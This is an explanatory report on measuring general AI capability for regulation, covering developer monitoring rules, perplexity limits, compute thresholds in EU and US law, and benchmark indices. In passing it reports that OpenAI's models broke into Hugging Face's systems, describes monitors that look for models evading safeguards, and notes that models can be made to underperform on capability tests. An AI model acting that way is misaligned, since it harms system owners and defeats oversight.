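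General scores can also give a developer false reassurance. A model may gain a new ability, such as interpreting video of laboratory work, without scoring higher on the usual benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that experts consider such abilities separately, even in a model that scores below the frontier. The same problem affects comparisons with older models that a company has already judged safe. A template framework that the research organisation METR (2025) based mainly on the EU Code has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", and the reliability of such a judgement depends on the range of abilities compared.

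### General triggers that lead to safeguards

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI went beyond testing and introduced a monitoring rule for every model "of Sol capability or higher". Sol, the reference point, is an earlier OpenAI model. The rule, published that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers training by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, and evaluations that involve tools.

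Under this rule, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, the small unit of text a model produces in one step. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

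This rule is a general-capability trigger for a substantial safeguard, because it applies to any model as capable as Sol, even one that has crossed no domain threshold. However, the post gives no test for "Sol capability", so an outsider could not tell whether the rule covers a model slightly better than Sol at coding and slightly worse at biology.

OpenAI used general capability to set the minimum level of protection for Astra, but a domain threshold still brought stricter rules. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra.

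By November the general rules had become broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outside customers. Like protecting the weights, these measures do not depend on the domain, so a developer can tie them to general capability. In August the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring such safeguards together, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. OpenAI thereby conceded part of the critics' case, but it kept the domain thresholds.

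Anthropic has tied a temporary restriction to general progress in its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of the essay, when Anthropic has trained a model more advanced than its predecessors, it waits 14 days before using that model in research on making later ones more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

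Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Much research could plausibly be classified either way, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for building the next one. The rule is still a restriction trigger, and it applies without any finding about biology or cyber offence.

### Proposed limits based on perplexity

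In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a general measure to limit development across the industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

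loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability of each correct token), over N tokens

perplexity = e^loss, using natural logarithms

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a model that always gave it one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

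Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week later, proposes a series of such thresholds, with developers demonstrating safeguards before they pass each one. The Frontier Model Forum had already listed the measure, perplexity, among the indicators that developers can track during training. OpenAI changed the consequence from a closer look at the model to a halt. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

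Perplexity is calculated from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect what the model learns afterwards. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's figures, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so it may track future progress better, but a developer that reached the limit could still put its effort into later training.

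Pachocki acknowledged this problem and others, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists. Companies test on different data, so a score of 0.8 at one may not be comparable to 0.8 at another. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI made the same objection. Loss also has a minimum above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows what that minimum is. As models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity should correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would permit increasingly large jumps in ability.

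Some researchers at METR were more favourable. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and a colleague who thought it much better than compute alone because it reflects efficiency gains. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would have to offset.

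## Can training compute stand in for general capability?

Laws in the EU, California and New York already use training compute as a general measure of AI models. Unlike perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining, the EU's compute count includes later training and doesn't require companies to agree on test data. But compute measures effort, so a law that relies on it assumes that more effort produces a more capable model and that the resulting ability is broad. The EU has one compute figure for each assumption, a higher one to identify the most capable models and a lower one to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

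### What makes a model general-purpose in EU law

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks or set a minimum score. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, reject a list of required abilities as unworkable because these models have too many uses. Under the indicator they give instead, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

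The figure derives from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and their developers trained them on a large amount of data. Compute reflects both quantities. For most large language models, it is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

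The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of about the right size, and seven came out between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The exception had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22. A much smaller model, with 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, reached 1.3 × 10^23. Only the smaller of these two models passes 10^23 FLOP, but the estimates don't show which of them can do more kinds of work.

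The Commission's own examples show that training compute is a weak guide to breadth. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the indicator, because it produces text and uses ten times the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission would still exclude it because it is competent only at a narrow set of tasks. For the same reason, it would exclude a model that only generates music from written prompts. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute doesn't meet the indicator, since it generates neither language nor pictures. Conversely, an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

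Breadth therefore comes mainly from what a developer trains a model on. Compute correlates with breadth because companies that use this much compute on a language model usually train it on a wide range of text. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may take benchmarks into account later. For now, the test that overrides the compute indicator has no numerical criteria. Burden and colleagues designed their four-domain scheme to fill that gap.

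### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

All providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Examples of systemic risk in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale.

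Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters passes that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The transcription model would not enter the class however much compute it used, because it isn't general-purpose.

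The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually use 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold.

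As a general rule, providers must count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training examples written by the same model or another one). If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Providers can leave out computation for safety tests and failed experiments that only taught their researchers something.

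### Rebuttal and designation

A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52 of the Act by arguing in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results to support this. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards don't count as a reason for exclusion, because needing them implies that the risk exists. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

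The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and first met before enforcement began in August 2026. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

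The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, and whether the model handles text, images or other kinds of input and output. One criterion covers capability directly, including benchmark results, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Others concern reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

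Annex XIII is the closest thing in the scheme to a composite threshold. It lets the Commission treat moderate strength in many respects as equivalent to high-impact capabilities. However, it has no weights or aggregation rule, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies. The mix of criteria also makes a designation harder to interpret, because a mediocre model with millions of users and a highly capable model with few users could both qualify.

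Rebuttal is more likely to correct a mistake than designation is, because a provider has a strong incentive to object when the compute threshold wrongly includes its model, whereas the Commission has to notice a model that the threshold wrongly leaves out. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class whatever its compute. But according to the Commission's guidelines, until it adopts further criteria, a provider has a duty to notify only if its model meets the compute threshold or is a large modification of a model already in the class. The developer of a model that matched the leading models using 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have no duty to notify.

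### The figures in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

| Rule | Training compute | Further conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU indicator of a general-purpose model | over 10^23 | generates language, or images or video from text | documentation and copyright duties |
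| EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | over 10^25 | model is general-purpose; provider may rebut | evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, SB 53 | over 10^26 | broad training data and use; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | over 10^26 | also aimed at developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | published safety framework, incident reports |

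A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would face the EU's heavier duties but none of California's duties for frontier models. The Californian law also handles breadth differently, applying to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. These are features of the design, so nobody has to test how many tasks the model can perform.

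In California, compute is part of the definition of a frontier model. A developer above the compute threshold can't avoid the definition by showing that its model is weak, and the state has no counterpart to the EU's Annex XIII for a strong model below the threshold. This makes the law more predictable than the EU's but also more dependent on one number. The revenue condition spares small firms, but it doesn't measure a model's capability.

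### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute was an attractive measure in large part because it can be estimated before training, which gives a regulator months to prepare. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after its release, when customers start to use it.

Compute is also easy to count and hard to misreport. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a capability test, but hiding a data centre's electricity use is much harder.

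Training compute also correlates with broad ability. Researchers have found that as developers train larger language models on more text, the models' text prediction improves in a regular way, and they tend to improve at many tasks at once. This is the basis for using compute as a composite measure, because a regulator can expect general improvement without choosing domains or weights. However, improvement is much less regular for any particular skill than for text prediction.

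Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and calls the figure an initial threshold. It adds that the thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Compute arguably predicts capability among language models trained at about the same time. It predicts generality only if a regulator already knows that the training data was broad, and it is an even weaker predictor of risk.

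### Filter or verdict

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds depends on using them only to select models for further tests. They also value how little this filter burdens other developers. Frontier training is so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups without anyone having to test their models.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the language model company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds then in law were shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued mainly that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training can all raise performance without much more compute. She also found no good scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

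Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with about 22 times as many parameters. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama still used only about a fifth as much compute, roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP compared with Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24.

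This comparison weakens the case for a fixed compute threshold more than the case for using compute at all. Falcon came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and a regulator choosing which of this year's models to examine doesn't need a measure that also ranks them correctly against last year's. But this defense of compute works only if someone keeps adjusting the threshold. Hooker proposed setting thresholds that move automatically, for example by covering a fixed top percentage of models by training compute, and combining compute with other measures in an index. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to supplement compute with other metrics. They and Hooker disagree largely about whether a law with only a fixed compute threshold is a sensible first step or gives false assurance.

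The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, coordinated a pool of experts on this question from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six external studies in October 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* deals with compute in the AI Act, and the other five cover generality, capability, modified models, safety benchmarks and reach. The work informed the Commission's guidelines, which kept compute as the trigger and left benchmarks as evidence for rebuttal or designation. The Commission in effect adopted compute as a filter, but its presumption goes further than Heim and Koessler's version because the heavier duties apply before any test confirms what the model can do.

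### Better algorithms and a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, a fixed line is out by a factor of ten after:

years = ln(10) ÷ ln(r)

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it drops to a tenth of its original level in about 2.1 years, or about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold each year. An ability that once required 10^25 FLOP would need only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10^22 at the faster rate. The latter is below even the indicator for a general-purpose model.

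Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. They measured text prediction in models up to 2023, so the rate for reasoning or for dangerous skills since then could be quite different. Even if compute needs halved only every 14 months, the compute needed to match the performance that a fixed threshold was set to capture would fall tenfold in under four years.

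These gains are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to capture models at a fixed level of ability. But companies also spend more on training each year, so more models pass the existing threshold, which is a reason to raise it if it is meant to capture only the leading models. The AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, and on that reading the threshold should rise. A regulator worried about a particular danger would want to lower it, because a model that can help build a weapon doesn't become safer when more capable models appear.

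### Cases that training compute misranks

OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is its newer and stronger model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which at the time brought large gains for relatively little compute. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published either total. If it is right, a compute threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, since developers would scale up post-training too.

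Distillation is harder for a compute rule to handle. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger parent model, and the smaller model gains abilities that would have taken much more compute to learn from scratch. The European Commission leaves the parent's training out of the smaller model's total. Suppose, with invented figures, that training the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating private training examples with it took 5 × 10^23, and training the smaller model on them took 3 × 10^24. The smaller model's total would be 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the EU figure. Including the parent's training would raise the total to more than five times the EU figure.

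One reason to exclude the parent's compute is that counting it would bring in many small models that learned only one modest skill from a large one. The Commission also treats further development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation when it explains why. A company's own distilled models may therefore inherit the parent's duties. This approach wouldn't cover a separate model that a rival trained on the parent's answers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

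Under the Commission's indicator, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties for the result only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use that much. A change that uses much less compute could remove a model's refusals or teach it a specialised skill, and the company that made it would not take on those duties.

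Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and their users can pay for longer reasoning or for several attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and a program can check its answers. Ten independent attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer to 97% without changing the training compute. Two customers with the same model may therefore have access to very different capabilities.

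Adding run-time computation to the training total would not solve this, because the amount used depends on each customer's budget and a regulator couldn't know it before release. It makes more sense to keep training compute as the filter and give models ample run-time computation in the tests that follow. Those tests would cover only models above the training threshold, so a small model that becomes highly capable with enough run-time computation would need another trigger, such as a benchmark score.

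### How many models pass, and the Commission's review

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so the count depends on estimates of chips, training time and model size. The count was well out of date a year later. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list should eventually give a better count of those models.

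The threshold can still work as a filter when dozens of models exceed it, but many of those models will be well behind the leaders, and their providers will have reason to contest the presumption. The Commission has said that it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 when it judges such a case. That is sensible, but it means officials will increasingly apply an unwritten higher threshold, one provider at a time, through a process that the Act describes as exceptional.

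Pressure to change the figure began before the duties applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. It can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the whole AI Act.

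The review has moved slowly since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note, reported that the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but had given criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. The figure was unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That text includes the EU's first substantive amendment of the Act, which postponed rules on high-risk AI systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August.

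Raising the compute threshold alone would relieve providers of weaker models, but it would also exclude efficient models that are strong for their compute, and the Commission would then have to find those models itself. Article 51 tells the Commission to supplement the benchmarks as well as amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission first added a capability test that triggered notification, such as the benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, it could raise the compute threshold with less risk of missing a capable model.

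### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act mainly applies when a provider places a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those in research, development or prototyping before that point. A company could therefore train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP, use it only for its own research, and argue that the Act doesn't apply. But the European Commission also considers a model placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

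Recital 97 goes further and exempts a company's own model from the duties if the model serves purely internal processes that are not essential in this way and don't affect anyone's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do, which suggests that the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, and the exclusion for research is in the article itself. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

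The question became more pressing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. She argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act, and that this matters especially for AI systems that help build their successors. A company might use such a system for months before selling anything based on it.

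California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. Compute is a good measure for this purpose because a company uses it whether or not it releases the model, while an outside tester may have no access to a model that only employees can use.

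## Can many benchmark scores be reduced to one number?

Unlike training compute, benchmark scores show what a finished model can do, but developers publish many of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 release and 43 in Kimi K2.5's. A regulator who wants a single cutoff must combine these scores into one number. A plain average works badly if the list contains twenty maths tests and two vision tests, because the result is mostly a maths score. Several statistical methods instead derive the weights from the data, and they also help show how much a single number leaves out.

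### Principal component analysis on a small table

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. In this invented example, five models take three tests, and the last two columns give the PCA results.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Vision | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 | −2.50 | 0.49 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 65 | −0.08 | −0.93 |
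| C | 50 | 30 | 65 | −0.08 | −0.93 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 55 | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 65 | 2.14 | 0.21 |

The analysis first standardises each column by subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Model D's 60 in maths is 10 points above the average of 50, and the standard deviation is 14.1, so its standardised score is 0.71. Its 55 in vision is only 5 points below average, but the vision scores spread less, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so its standardised score is −0.79. Without this step, the tests with the widest spread would dominate the result.

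Next comes the search for weights. Their squares must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. For this table the best weights are 0.63 for maths, 0.63 for coding and 0.46 for vision. Maths and coding get more weight because they have a correlation of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement), while vision has a correlation of only 0.45 with each of them. Model D's score on the first component is then:

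0.63 × 0.71 + 0.63 × 0.71 + 0.46 × (−0.79) = 0.53

Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the whole table has a variance of 3. The first component has a variance of 2.23, which is 74% of the total. PCA then repeats the search among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component. The resulting second component has weights of 0.32 for maths, 0.32 for coding and −0.89 for vision, and accounts for 22% of the variance. Model D scores highest on it because it is good at maths and coding but poor at vision.

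The first component does not show that unevenness. Model D ranks above B and C, although it scores 10 points lower than either on vision. B and C tie, although C scores 10 points higher on maths and B scores 10 points higher on coding.

The first component can explain a large share of the variance even when the tests are unrelated. With three unrelated tests, its share would be at least a third, and chance agreement in a small table would push it higher. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random tables of the same shape, and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones. Some also use factor analysis, a method closely related to PCA that explains scores by a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus noise specific to each test.

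### How the Epoch index links different tests

PCA needs a complete table, and few models take all the same tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the gaps with a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses this formula:

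expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's index score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α_b is its slope. Epoch AI compares capability and difficulty to Elo ratings in chess, which can rate puzzles as well as players. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

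A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Two benchmarks in Epoch's data, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
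| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near its difficulty, but gives little information about the rest, because they all score close to 0% or 100%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

Models that took different tests can be compared through a model that took both. Suppose every slope is 0.1. Model P scores 50% on an old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model Q scores 90% on the old test, so it is 22 points more capable than P. Q scores 27% on a new test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above Q's capability. Model R takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty. R is therefore about 42 points more capable than P, although they have no test in common. The real calculation uses many such links at once and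 estimates the slopes, capabilities and difficulties together.

Each link assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If the old test covers maths, the new one covers coding, and Q is unusually good at maths, then the new test will look harder than it is and R's score will be too high. Using many overlapping models reduces this error only if they aren't all lopsided in the same direction.

The index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose a single number for simplicity and admit that it cannot fully describe a model. The formula still predicted scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in actual results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

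A stronger check compared the index with data from outside it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes humans. Ho and colleagues found that index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore gave more information about performance on longer tasks than a typical single benchmark did, at least for METR's tasks, many of which involve software.

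According to Epoch AI, the published index now combines 41 benchmarks and gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of capability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

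Rates of change are harder to infer from the index than rankings. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress. When they tested it on simulated data with no accelerations, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend following up an alarm with other evidence, so a detector of this kind could at most support an examination trigger. The rule proposed by Anterola and colleagues should produce fewer false alarms because it requires a much sharper acceleration than the doubling this detector looked for.

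### Evidence for one dominant dimension

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The largest factor in human test scores usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in AI models, using scores from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Removing near-duplicates cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, each with results on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor explained much of the variation. A smaller factor combined knowledge with reading and writing.

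Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had analysed a smaller sample of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that these abilities are not a single thing. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text), and which together accounted for 82% of the variation. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples produced similar groups. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so improving one ability may weaken another.

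The three-factor result is compatible with one dominant component. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56. For n tests with an average correlation r, the first principal component must hold at least this share of the variance:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With Burnell and colleagues' figures, that comes to about 58%. Their method divides this shared variation among related factors, whereas PCA puts as much of it as possible into one component. The same data can therefore support a claim of either three abilities or one, depending on the method.

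The components are also useful for prediction. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced standard benchmark scores to a few components and used these, instead of model size, to predict how models would do on other tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) hid some of the scores in a table of benchmark results and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate with two dimensions. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

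All 133 benchmarks in their table had positive weights of fairly similar size on the first component, so no single kind of test dominated it. They calculated these weights after filling in missing scores with their own two-dimensional method, which could exaggerate the pattern. But in the reported scores alone, models higher on the first component still tended to score higher on 131 of the 133 benchmarks.

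Other work from 2026 gives a wide range of figures for the dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses five older benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies PCA to the data behind the index.

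| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | at least 58% (calculated from the average correlation) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66%, as Krakauer reports it |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
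| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, complete parts of their table | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23, all on cybersecurity | 95% |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85% for Ilić and Gignac's factor, so published accounts of the same result differ. A high share does not necessarily indicate generality. The highest figure in the table, in the last row, comes from tests in a single domain, where tasks resemble one another and a common ranking is unsurprising. The ten-benchmark analysis similarly treats its 75% as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

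Progress over time also inflates the figures. Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so scores from several years of models will correlate strongly across tests even if the skills are unrelated. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's average trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains only part of the correlation.

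Krakauer also argues that the dominant dimension is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. He acknowledges that the later group, which contains only four models, is too small to confirm a change. When he added models to the sample one by one in order of release, the share stayed above 90%.

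Another possibility is that the first component measures model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of public scores appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. If the finding holds for the leading models, an index partly repeats information that a regulator could get from size or training compute. Benchmark scores would still add information about the effects of better data and training methods.

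### What "Claudiness" reveals

Epoch's own analysis found a second component about as large as the biggest that random data would produce, so its statistical significance is borderline. Its largest weights were these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer's screen interface | 0.37 |
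| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | understanding physics in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |

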